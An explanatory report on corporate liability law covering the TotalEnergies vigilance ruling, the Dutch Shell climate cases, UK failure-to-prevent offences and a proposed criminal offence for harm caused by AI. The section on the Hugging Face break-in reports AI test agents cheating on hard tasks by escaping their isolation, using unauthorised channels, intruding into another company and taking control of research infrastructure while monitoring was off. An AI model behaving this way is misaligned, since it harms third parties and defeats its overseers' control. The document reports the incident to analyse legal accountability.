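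At the trial in February 2026, TotalEnergies argued that the vigilance law, written in response to Rana Plaza, covers specific dangers that a company can control. The company said that climate change is a worldwide phenomenon with countless causes, and that French law already requires companies to report on it separately. The public prosecutor gave an opinion agreeing that the vigilance law did not extend to climate change.

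The statute protects "the environment" without defining it, so the court looked at the parliamentary record. Dominique Potier, who steered the bill through the National Assembly, had spoken of protecting the planet and referred to the 2015 conference that produced the Paris Agreement on climate change. The OECD guidelines behind the law also list greenhouse gases among the environmental effects of business. The court concluded that "environment" includes the climate. It treated the reporting rules as a separate obligation that could not narrow the vigilance law, and noted that most large companies, including TotalEnergies, already put climate risks in their plans.

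The court agreed with TotalEnergies that the law does not make a company responsible for all the warming since the Industrial Revolution. A company only has to take reasonable steps to address its own contribution. Lawyers call this an obligation of means rather than result, so a company does not breach it just because the planet keeps warming. The duty therefore avoids the problem of tracing harm to its source, because a claimant can show that a company adds to the danger without linking a particular flood to the company's oil.

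An appeal court could reasonably read the record differently. Remarks about the planet in a parliamentary report are weaker evidence than a clause about emissions would have been. In 2021 parliament added an explicit duty concerning deforestation for companies that sell farm and forest products, so it can name a specific environmental risk when it wants to. But parliament chose a broad word in 2017 and has not narrowed it since.

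### Why customers' emissions count

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international accounting standard, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as refineries, and Scope 2 covers those from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers its other indirect emissions, including those from customers who use its products. TotalEnergies reported 34 million tonnes for Scopes 1 and 2 together in 2024 and 342 million tonnes for Scope 3, about 91 per cent of the total.

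The vigilance plan covered only the 34 million tonnes, which TotalEnergies already knew how to reduce. The company's targets for its operations were in line with the EU's, but it expected its Scope 3 emissions to grow.

The law applies to harm that results from a company's activities. NYU Stern's *TotalEnergies* (2026) describes the court's approach to this as a two-part test of how strongly the company's production causes the emissions and whether the company can influence them. On causation, the court reasoned that companies extract oil to sell it and customers then burn it, so extraction leads to emissions wherever and whenever the oil is burned. It quoted a 2024 UK Supreme Court decision about oil wells in Surrey: "If no oil is extracted, no combustion emissions will occur."

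The court relied on TotalEnergies' own disclosures to assess its influence over customers' emissions. The company had published Scope 3 figures since 2016, so it could hardly argue that they were too difficult to calculate. It had also acknowledged that it could affect customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sells. The court held that these emissions were among the risks the company had to identify, so its plan was incomplete.

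Using disclosures in this way could discourage companies from making them. Debevoise advises companies to keep their vigilance plans, sustainability reports and climate promises consistent, and some may do so by promising less in all three. They have less freedom to withhold emissions data, because EU rules require many large companies to publish figures for significant Scope 3 emissions. But the EU is reducing the number of companies those rules cover.

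### What the court ordered and what it refused

The court ordered TotalEnergies to add Scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures for dealing with them, within six months of formally receiving the judgment. It did not tell the company which measures to choose or which other dangers to list. TotalEnergies also had to pay each of the five claimants €20,000 towards their legal costs.

The claimants had asked for much more. They wanted the court to impose cuts in oil and gas, measured by either production or emissions, and to stop the company developing new fields. They based their preferred cuts on a pathway from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and offered one from the International Energy Agency (IEA) as a fallback:

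| Pathway | Oil by 2030 | Oil by 2050 | Gas by 2030 | Gas by 2050 | Starting year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (2018) | −37 per cent | −87 per cent | −25 per cent | −74 per cent | 2010 |
| IEA (updated 2023) | −21 per cent | −78 per cent | −22 per cent | −90 per cent | 2022 |

They also asked for a penalty of 0.01 per cent of the company's yearly turnover for each day of delay, which would be about $20 million a day on sales of $200 billion, but the court imposed none.

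The court refused to set a target because the statute leaves the choice of measures to the company. A judge can check that the plan's measures are reasonable, concrete and suited to the risks, and that the company carries them out, but cannot write the measures. The court called the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit on warming an important benchmark but noted that it is a goal states set for themselves.

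TotalEnergies must still show that its new measures are good enough. The court also postponed its decision on a second claim, based on a French Civil Code provision that lets judges order reasonable measures to prevent ecological damage. On 21 January 2027 the case returns to the pre-trial judge, who manages its progress, so a ruling on the new plan will probably come later.

Columbia Law School describes two ways for the court to proceed. It could check whether the measures satisfy the statute without discussing volumes or dates. Or it could decide that it must compare the measures to recognised climate pathways in order to judge them, which would bring it much closer to setting a target. The second seems hard to avoid if the company proposes a real but small measure, because a judge would need some idea of what is adequate before rejecting it.

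On the day of the judgment, TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to limit its production and said it would supplement the plan, drawing on its sustainability report. That report describes how the company helps customers to reduce emissions, for instance by selling more electricity and biofuel. The company aims to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 25 per cent between 2015 and 2030, and had cut it by 18 per cent by the end of 2025.

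Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of energy, so this target does not limit total emissions. A company that cuts intensity by 25 per cent and sells a third more energy emits as much as before. The court noted that TotalEnergies expects its Scope 3 emissions to rise from 342 million tonnes to about 400 million by 2030. If the court accepts existing policies as sufficient, the company could comply mainly by copying material between documents.

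On 27 July 2026 TotalEnergies announced that it would appeal. It maintains that the law does not cover climate change and that a company cannot be responsible for customers it does not control. The appeal does not suspend the order to revise the plan, because the court made its decision immediately enforceable.

### Whether vigilance plans change conduct

The evidence that the law changes what companies publish is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they do. Still, some companies appear not to have published a plan. In 2021 Sherpa, one of the claimants against TotalEnergies, and the French charity CCFD-Terre Solidaire identified 263 companies that the law appeared to cover and could not find plans for 44 of them. Both groups campaign for stricter rules, but a missing plan is fairly easy to verify. Verfassungsblog reports that critics found many of the published plans too weak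 to identify and prevent the relevant risks.

TotalEnergies added climate change to its plan after the claimants complained, so the threat of a lawsuit probably influenced the plan. The effect on its emissions is much less clear. The company reports that emissions from its operations have fallen 28 per cent since 2015, but that period began before the law existed, and other rules and energy prices also affected emissions. A company can also lower its figures by selling an oil field to a buyer who keeps pumping. The claimants asked the court to prevent this, but the order does not mention asset sales.

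A better test would compare companies just above the threshold of 5,000 employees with similar companies just below it, before and after 2017. If emissions or injuries at suppliers fell faster at the larger companies, the law would be a likely cause. This test would work better for factory safety than for oil, since there are few oil companies.

### The Dutch case against Shell

Dutch judges went further than the Paris court, but only for a time. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, had no vigilance law to rely on, so it sued Shell under an article of the Dutch Civil Code that makes people liable for breaching unwritten standards of proper conduct. The judges interpreted those standards in the light of human rights.

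In May 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its group's emissions by a net 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included customers' emissions, about 90 per cent of Shell's total, but required only best efforts to reduce those. The court based the figure on the reduction the whole world would need to make to limit warming to 1.5°C.

In November 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the order against Shell. According to Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024), the court found that Shell owed a duty of care to reduce its emissions but that judges could not hold it to a particular percentage. Milieudefensie welcomed the court's findings that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right and that large polluters must help provide it.

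A percentage cut in emissions that is right for the world may be wrong for one company. Suppose a power station switches from coal to gas, and its emissions fall from 100 tonnes a day to 50. The gas supplier's Scope 3 emissions rise by 50 tonnes a day, although the world's emissions fall by the same amount (ignoring gas that leaks on the way). A court that ordered the supplier to cut its emissions by 45 per cent might prevent the switch. The Court of Appeal found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which an oil and gas company such as Shell should cut its emissions.

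The court also doubted that the order would work. Shell sells much more fuel than it produces, so it could have met the target by ceasing to resell other companies' fuel. Another trader would have taken over those sales, and customers would have burned just as much fuel. Shell already had its own target for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and the court saw no sign that the company was about to miss it.

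These are reasons to refuse this particular number on this evidence. Norton Rose Fulbright points out that a claimant could still succeed if scientists agreed on a target for such companies and it would be effective.

Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that a duty without a target is not binding enough. The court heard the case on 22 May 2026. It will decide, without considering new evidence, whether the lower judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). It could also refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice or send the case back to an appeal court. The case was still pending in mid-October, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026). In *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026) expect a judgment between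 April and September 2027.

In May 2026 Milieudefensie began a second case against Shell, this time without asking for a specific percentage cut in emissions. The case builds on the Court of Appeal's remark that investment in new oil and gas fields might breach Shell's duty. It asks a court in Amsterdam to bar Shell from producing oil or gas in any field it decided to develop after 1 January 2022, and from selling those fields. A similar case against the bank ING seeks to end its finance for clients connected with new fossil fuel projects and to cut its emissions.

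A ban on new fields would be much easier to check than a percentage cut in emissions, because an investment decision has a date. It would also close the loophole of complying by selling a field. But the judges would still have to explain why new fields are unlawful when states continue to license them. Shell has had its headquarters in London since 2022, so the Amsterdam court must also decide whether it can hear the case. Roessingh and colleagues, who work at a corporate law firm, warn that accepting Milieudefensie's arguments could let campaigners use Dutch courts to sue companies from anywhere in the world.

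### Why judges accept the duty but avoid the number

Columbia Law School sees courts in several countries converging on an approach in which they recognise a company's duty but leave it to decide how to comply. The main European cases mostly fit this description:

| Case | Did the court accept a duty or liability? | Did it set a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, district court, 2021 | Yes | 45 per cent by 2030 |
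| Shell, appeal court, 2024 | Yes | No |
| RWE, 2025 | In principle | No, the claim failed on the facts |
| BMW and Mercedes-Benz, 2026 | No | No |
| TotalEnergies, 2026 | Yes, under the vigilance law | No |

In the RWE case, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the German power company to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake. That percentage was RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In 2025 a German appeal court dismissed the claim because it put the risk of a flood reaching his house at only about 1 per cent over 30 years. Critics objected that this risk estimate ignored how climate effects build up over time. But the court accepted that an emitter can be liable in proportion to its contribution, as the Dutch article *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven* notes.

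Proportional liability is a promising way to address diffuse harm because a court does not have to find a single culprit, but it is expensive to use. Lliuya's case took almost ten years, for a claim of about €17,000.

Germany's highest civil court has been less receptive. In May 2026 it rejected lawsuits by campaigners who wanted to stop BMW and Mercedes-Benz selling petrol and diesel cars after 2030. The court did not accept that judges had a role in the matter. According to Chambers, which also publishes Roessingh and colleagues, this was the first final judgment by a top European civil court on whether private law obliges companies to reduce emissions.

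The judges' caution reflects some reasonable objections from the companies. Shell argues that if it produced less, other companies would supply the oil. This is partly true, and a simple model of the market shows how much difference it makes. When one company withholds a barrel, the price rises slightly, so other producers pump more and consumers use less. The fraction of the barrel that stays unburned is:

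d / (d + s)

Here d is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1 per cent, and s is the percentage by which other producers' output rises. If the two are equal, half the barrel stays unburned. If other producers respond three times as strongly as consumers, a quarter does. Shell itself argues that rivals would meet the demand at a higher cost to consumers, and a higher price would normally lead people to use somewhat less. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect a smaller effect from a cut in production, but not to expect none. It is much stronger against an order that Shell could satisfy by transferring its resale business to another trader.

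TotalEnergies argues that it should not be held responsible for how customers use its products, because it does not decide whether a motorist drives a petrol or an electric car. It warns that the court's reasoning could make carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and defence companies responsible for how people use their products too. But motorists choose from what companies sell and governments permit, so the oil company and the driver both contribute to the same tonne of carbon dioxide. Counting that tonne twice does no harm in a risk map, since either party might be able to prevent it. Setting a binding target or awarding damages, however, requires dividing the responsibility, and the accounting rules provide no method for doing so.

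The companies' best argument is that energy policy belongs to parliaments. Cutting oil production faster affects jobs, fuel bills and national security, and the disruption of tankers in the Strait of Hormuz during the war on Iran has made national security a more urgent concern. Judges hear mainly from the two sides in front of them and cannot compensate a town that loses its refinery. This argument has less force against the French duty, which parliament itself enacted, than against a Dutch duty that judges derived from an unwritten standard. It is strongest against a court setting the size of the cut, because the claimants in Paris offered two respectable pathways with different cuts, and choosing between them is as much a political decision as a scientific one.

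### How legislators responded

The EU briefly tried to supply what the French law lacked. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of June 2024 used the French law as a model and extended the duty to large companies across the Union. It also required each company to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan, with targets for 2030 and then every five years to 2050. Companies would have set their own targets, but would have had to make their best efforts to align their business with the 1.5°C limit. A regulator could have compared each target with that limit.

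The EU abandoned this requirement before it took effect. In December 2025, negotiators reached a deal on the Omnibus amendments, which were meant to reduce the burden on business. The amendments removed the transition plans and the EU-wide rules on civil liability. They also limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million.

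The Paris court held that removing the transition plans left the rest of the directive's duties intact, including the duty to look for environmental harm. Member states may also keep stricter laws, so the French duty survives. TotalEnergies correctly replies that the directive does not cover what customers do with a product. The court used the directive only to support its reading of French law, but that exclusion could matter if France rewrites its law to match the directive.

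In 2024 the American states of Vermont and New York adopted laws that charge the largest fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change, in proportion to their emissions over earlier decades. New York set the total at $75 billion over 25 years. A legislature can choose such a figure and divide it among companies by formula, without asking a court to trace any particular damage. The federal government sued both states in 2025 to block the laws. The US Supreme Court is considering whether communities in Colorado can use state law to claim climate damages from ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company.

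New Zealand's government has gone in the opposite direction. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed Michael Smith, a Māori climate activist, to take seven large companies, including the dairy company Fonterra, to trial over their emissions. The court decided only that he should have the chance to prove they were liable. According to Columbia Law School, the government has since decided to pass legislation barring such claims against companies before the case reaches trial.

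Barring these claims is consistent with the view that parliaments should decide climate policy, and it spares companies years of uncertainty about a duty that no statute describes. But it leaves a gap unless parliament regulates the same emissions. New Zealand makes fuel suppliers pay for emissions through a trading scheme but exempts methane from livestock, although agriculture produces about half the country's greenhouse gases. If these claims were barred, Fonterra would face neither a charge for the methane from its suppliers' cows nor a lawsuit over it.

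## Failure-to-prevent offences and their proposed use for AI

The campaigners who sued TotalEnergies had to show what its plan lacked. British law on safety at work reverses that burden. If prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Since 2010 Parliament has used a similar structure to make companies criminally liable for failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a similar offence for harm that AI systems cause. Slabe is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia.

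### The duty to keep people safe at work

Before 1974, British safety law consisted of separate statutes for factories, mines and other workplaces. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 added a general duty on every employer to protect the health and safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and to run its business so that it does not expose other people to danger. Unlike a rule about boiler valves, this duty covers any danger that an employer's work creates, including one that nobody had thought of in 1974.

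The phrase "reasonably practicable" comes from older law. In 1949 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner killed when an unsupported part of an underground roadway collapsed. It held that an employer must weigh the risk against the cost and trouble of removing it, and may leave the risk in place only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to it. For example, if a guard rail costs £10,000 and would prevent injuries with an expected cost of £8,000, the employer would normally still have to install it.

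Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister replied that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, because the Act required them to (Hansard, 1975). The Court of Appeal ruled in 2002 that the reversed burden is compatible with the presumption of innocence.

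An employer can break Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 without hurting anyone. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for poor maintenance of a cooling system that could have spread legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any bacteria had reached the public. Inspectors can also order an employer to stop dangerous work before an accident happens.

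### How much safer the Act made work

Spence (2022) reports in *Reflections on Robens* that the rate of fatal injuries at work fell by 88 per cent between 1974 and 2019/20. Spence was chief statistician at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act. The HSE (2026) counted 126 worker deaths in 2025/26, compared with 495 in 1981.

The Act did not cause all of this decline. About 4,400 employees a year died at work in the early 1900s, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Historical picture*, so the decline began long before 1974. During the 1960s deaths fell by about 3.5 per cent a year. If that pace had continued, the rate would have fallen by about 80 per cent by 2019/20 anyway. Over roughly the same decades, the rate fell by 4.4 to 4.7 per cent a year in France, Spain, Canada and Poland, compared with 4.8 per cent in Britain.

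Many people also moved out of dangerous jobs. In the late 1960s about 150 workers a year died in mining and quarrying alone, roughly as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. The rate of non-fatal injuries fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. Researchers at the University of Warwick estimated that the shift to safer occupations would by itself have cut the rate by about 20 per cent, so it explains some 60 per cent of the fall. Nobody seems to have made an equally careful estimate for deaths.

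Spence still gives the Act part of the credit, especially for non-fatal injuries. These fell by 4 per cent a year in Britain, compared with 2.4 per cent in France and 2 per cent in Spain, although Germany did slightly better than Britain. Spence's conclusion is fair, but other differences between the countries could explain some of the gap.

It is much harder to judge how well the Act deals with slow harms. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that typically takes decades to develop. It killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024, many of whom had breathed the fibres before the 1980s. Yearly deaths rose about tenfold between 1974 and 2012. Spence leaves such diseases out of the assessment because they appear too late to show whether the Act was working. For the same reason, an inspector in 1980 could not have used the number of deaths to judge whether that year's asbestos precautions were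 good enough.

### From unsafe work to bribery and fraud

English law used to make it very difficult to convict large companies of crimes involving dishonesty. Prosecutors had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". The owner of a small firm might pay a bribe personally, but a multinational's overseas agent might pay one without the board knowing. Directors who avoided learning what their agents did made the company harder to prosecute.

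Failure-to-prevent offences punish a company for its own lack of precautions, so prosecutors do not have to prove that a director knew about the crime.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | What the company must prove to avoid conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | The company exposed people to a risk | It was not reasonably practicable to do more |
| Bribery Act 2010 | Someone acting for the company bribed another person to win business or an advantage for it | It had adequate procedures to prevent bribery |
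| Criminal Finances Act 2017 | A taxpayer evaded tax, and someone acting for the company criminally helped | It had reasonable procedures, or it was reasonable to have none |
| Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 | Someone acting for a large organisation committed fraud to benefit it or its clients | It had reasonable procedures, or it was reasonable to have none |

Suppose a salesperson at a large firm lies about a product to win orders. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the salesperson was acting for the firm, committed fraud and meant to benefit the firm or its clients. The firm is then guilty unless it proves on the balance of probabilities (that is, more likely than not) that its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable in all the circumstances. If the salesperson had cheated the firm itself, the firm would be a victim and would not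 be liable (Kingsley Napley, 2025).

The fraud offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and applies only to large organisations. According to Comsure's *Joint SFO-CPS Corporate Prosecution Guidance* (2025), an organisation is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and a balance sheet above £18 million.

### Few cases and little evidence about conduct

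Prosecutors have seldom taken these offences to trial. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, of failing to prevent bribery. The company had argued that a firm of its size did not need elaborate procedures. Petrofac, an oil services company, pleaded guilty in 2021 and had to pay £77 million. *Corporate bribery*, by Qureshi, O'Shea and Wilkinson, describes such guilty pleas by companies as rare.

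Some companies instead make a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a prosecutor suspends the case and the company accepts conditions that a judge has approved. On 1 May 2026 a judge approved one with Ultra Electronics, a British defence supplier whose agents had sought public contracts in Oman and Algeria. The company must pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and report annually for three years on its anti-bribery programme, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. The investigation took eight years, although Ultra reported the suspected corruption itself.

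New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) counts only 12 such agreements since Britain introduced them, and some concerned other crimes. But the sums can be large. The gambling company Entain agreed to pay £585 million, according to Chambers and Partners' *Anti-Corruption 2026*.

The tax offence had been in force for almost eight years before its first defendant, the accountancy firm Bennett Verby, appeared in court in August 2025. The case concerns alleged fraud over research tax credits, and the trial is provisionally set for 27 September 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2025). By August 2026 nobody had used the fraud offence in any publicised case, according to Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026).

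A shortage of cases could mean that companies now prevent these crimes, or that investigators rarely catch them. Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* reports greater awareness and better compliance since the fraud offence took effect, but this is a law firm's impression, and law firms sell compliance advice. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 also judged it favourably, relying mostly on what witnesses said. Bribery and fraud are secret, so a fall in known cases might only mean that people conceal them better. Changes in workplace safety are easier to measure because employers can hardly hide a worker's death.

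### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

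OpenAI had tried to isolate the tests from the internet. The tasks were very hard, and its models had never solved 198 of the 898. Many agents kept trying and began to look for ways to cheat. They got around the isolation, shared discoveries through unauthorised channels, and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of the answers. They obtained a limited amount of private data there, and also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some agents declined to join in and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

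Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July and traced the attack to its own models the next day. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

In late May, OpenAI staff had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these observations were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour ran on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

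### Slabe's offence

Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Criminal law offered no obvious alternative. A person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person. Although English law has recently made it easier to convict companies of crimes committed by their senior managers, and since 29 June 2026 this has applied to every kind of offence, an AI system is not a senior manager.

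The proposed offence therefore does not depend on a human crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute; and
- the defendant developed the system and deployed it, which includes putting it to use inside the company.

The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and models it on section 199. The burden falls on the company because it holds the evidence about its precautions.

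This standard is stricter than the one Schwarcz proposes for bank directors, who can be protected by even slight care. Besides imposing a fine, a court could order the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and supervise its safety programme. These orders might matter more than fines, since a fine as small as Ultra's would mean little to a leading AI company.

Slabe is sympathetic to strict civil liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful, but opposes strict criminal liability. Convictions are meant to condemn wrongdoing, and they would carry less condemnation if careful companies were convicted too. Strict criminal liability could also deter useful work. Society loses little if the law discourages some transport of nuclear waste, which serves one narrow purpose, but AI has many uses.

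The proposed AI offence is broader than the fraud offence it is modelled on, because fraud is always wrong but harm can come from lawful and even useful conduct. An AI system that gives mostly good medical advice will still harm some patients, and one that trades shares well will cause losses for other traders. A statute would have to define which harms count. Otherwise, a company would have to defend its precautions in a criminal court whenever a widely used product caused enough ordinary damage.

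It is also unclear how far the offence covers misuse. The first element concerns harm caused by an AI system's own conduct, but the defence also refers to precautions against "materially assisting or encouraging" harm. If a chatbot helped someone make a weapon, a court would have to decide whether that assistance was enough for a conviction. A clearer draft could easily settle this.

### Treating the AI as an employee

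Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the existing law on companies instead of adding an offence. In US law, a company is generally responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. Diamantis argues that if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own. Prosecutors could then charge the company with any ordinary offence, from fraud to computer crime.

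This would avoid defining a new kind of harm, because the existing offences already describe what is forbidden. But most serious crimes require a state of mind, such as intent. Diamantis would let courts infer this from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that investigating how an AI system behaves is complex and expensive. The company would also be equally guilty however good its safeguards were.

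In the Hugging Face incident, prosecutors might also struggle to show that OpenAI benefited from the break-in. OpenAI ran the tests to learn what its models could do, and scores that its agents obtained by cheating undermined that purpose. Prosecutors could argue that the agents were trying to complete the task OpenAI had set them, as a salesperson who lies to customers is trying to meet a target. A court could accept this, but it would need to stretch the idea of benefit, which Slabe's offence does not require.

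Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, takes a third position, closer to Slabe's but within civil law. Petrin thinks that existing rules on negligence and defective products can handle most harm from AI, and that the remaining gaps are probably narrow. Courts have so far examined the company's behaviour without treating the AI as a wrongdoer. Petrin would develop this approach by placing duties directly on companies and judging them by standards of care for whole organisations. This would help victims who sue, but Hugging Face had good commercial reasons not to sue.

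### Would OpenAI have had a defence?

If the offence had been in force in July 2026, prosecutors could easily have shown that an AI system's conduct caused some harm. Whether that harm was enough would depend on the threshold, which Slabe does not specify. The incident would not meet a threshold based on mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but it might meet one that counted the cost of investigating and repairing a serious intrusion.

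OpenAI had developed the model but had not released it. It had used the model in tests, though, so the proposal's definition of deployment would probably cover that use. This part of the proposal is well designed, since a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. Slabe notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions by models they were testing.

The case would then depend on OpenAI's precautions. The company could say that it had tested the isolation, and that the agents escaped through unknown weaknesses in another firm's software. It could also say that it had to reduce the safeguards to find out what the models could do.

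Prosecutors would have a strong reply that the need to remove some safeguards during a test does not explain why OpenAI left its monitoring off, since monitoring can raise an alarm without making a model less capable. They would also point to the warnings in May and the decision to resume testing in July. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because the company improved the system using what it learned from the investigation, and a court would have to consider what the version available in July would have caught. Even so, the published facts suggest that OpenAI would have struggled to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

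Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own report. A company that feared prosecution might publish less, on its lawyers' advice. Britain tries to limit this problem by treating companies more leniently if they report themselves, as Ultra did. But Clifford Chance expects the decision to self-report to become more finely balanced as prosecutors gain other ways to charge a company. A separate duty to report incidents would make disclosure depend less on the company's goodwill.

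Making internal tests count as deployment could also discourage testing, because a company can avoid an accident during a dangerous test by not running it. Nobody would then learn what the model can do. But a company that skipped the test would have a much weaker defence if the model later harmed the public. The statute could strengthen the incentive to test by listing adequate testing among the reasonable precautions.

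### Harms the offence would miss

The 1974 Act applies as soon as an employer exposes people to a risk, but Slabe's offence applies only after serious harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. The threat of prosecution could still change what companies do beforehand. A company that worries about a trial over a modest break-in by an AI agent has good reason to install monitors, and Slabe points out that the same kind of agent could attack a hospital network or a power grid. The threat helps prevent the largest accidents when they have the same causes as smaller ones, but it would not help much with a system that causes no serious harm until it is too powerful to stop.

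A legislature could make it a crime to run a dangerous AI system without reasonable precautions, even if no harm results. Similarly, US law already makes it a crime for banks to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such failures. Slabe cites this law as a precedent but would still require harm for the AI offence.

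The main argument for keeping the requirement of serious harm is fairness. France's Constitutional Council struck out fines under the vigilance law because companies could not tell what conduct the law would punish. Requiring serious harm at least confines prosecutions to cases where something has clearly gone wrong. The 1974 Act has no such requirement, but British courts and inspectors have had decades of accidents to help them work out what is reasonable. One compromise would be to let an AI regulator order a company to improve its precautions before any harm occurs, and make it a crime to disobey the order.

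The offence would hardly affect gradual disempowerment, which no single AI system would cause, and it is poorly suited to harm that takes decades to appear. Even ordinary cases are slow. In April 2025 prosecutors charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribes in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*. After a similar delay, a court would be judging a company's precautions around an AI model it had since replaced many times.

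### What counts as reasonable

Nobody yet knows which precautions are reasonable for the most capable AI systems. Even for bribery, the standard is unsettled 16 years after Parliament passed the Act. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so the Skansen case did not clarify it, and companies that make agreements with prosecutors do not test the "adequate procedures" defence at trial. Mondaq (2025) suggests that if United Insurance Brokers contests its case at trial, the judge could give valuable guidance on what "adequate procedures" means.

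Courts do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as adequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court found two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboats had them at the time, but the court reasoned that radios were cheap and useful, and that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors also left their tests unmonitored.

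The reversed burden matters most when the evidence is thin. If experts disagree about whether a precaution would have helped, prosecutors who had to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt would usually lose. Under Slabe's offence, the company would lose unless it could show that its choice was probably reasonable. This gives companies a reason to study risks they might otherwise prefer to ignore. It may also lead them to abandon useful work that they cannot be sure of defending. A jury that has just heard about a disaster may find it hard to believe that the precautions were good enough.

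Official guidance and experience would both reduce this uncertainty. Before July 2026 a company might have argued that it could not foresee its agents breaking into another firm during a test, but that argument would be very difficult to make now.

### Paperwork and working safeguards

Companies might respond to the offence by producing written policies, which are cheap and may impress a jury more than they protect the public. Prosecutors know about this problem. TLT's *CPS & SFO* summarises the official guidance on the fraud offence as requiring effective prevention beyond written policies, and Clifford Chance advises clients to check whether their controls are "tested and evidenced in practice rather than merely documented".

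AI companies may find it harder than other companies to use paperwork to hide inadequate safeguards. Before the Hugging Face incident, a file on OpenAI's safeguards could truthfully have described effective protections for its public products and extensive monitoring of its research, even though these did not cover the tests in question. But computer records can show which monitors were running, what they flagged and how long staff took to respond, and these facts are much easier to establish than whether a sales team has a culture of honesty.

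Slabe wants prosecutions to examine companies' safeguards in public, but also expects convictions to be rare and thinks the offence would mainly change how the industry treats risk. Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026) predicts that the first fraud cases will end in agreements more often than in contested trials. If AI cases also ended this way, companies might pay and promise reforms while courts seldom ruled on which precautions were enough.

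## Systemic-risk duties in the European Union

Two EU laws place preventive duties on technology companies whose products could cause large-scale harm. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties under either law even if no serious harm has occurred, whereas Slabe's proposed offence requires such harm. The fines in the French vigilance law, by contrast, were removed before it took effect.

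### Risk assessments by online platforms

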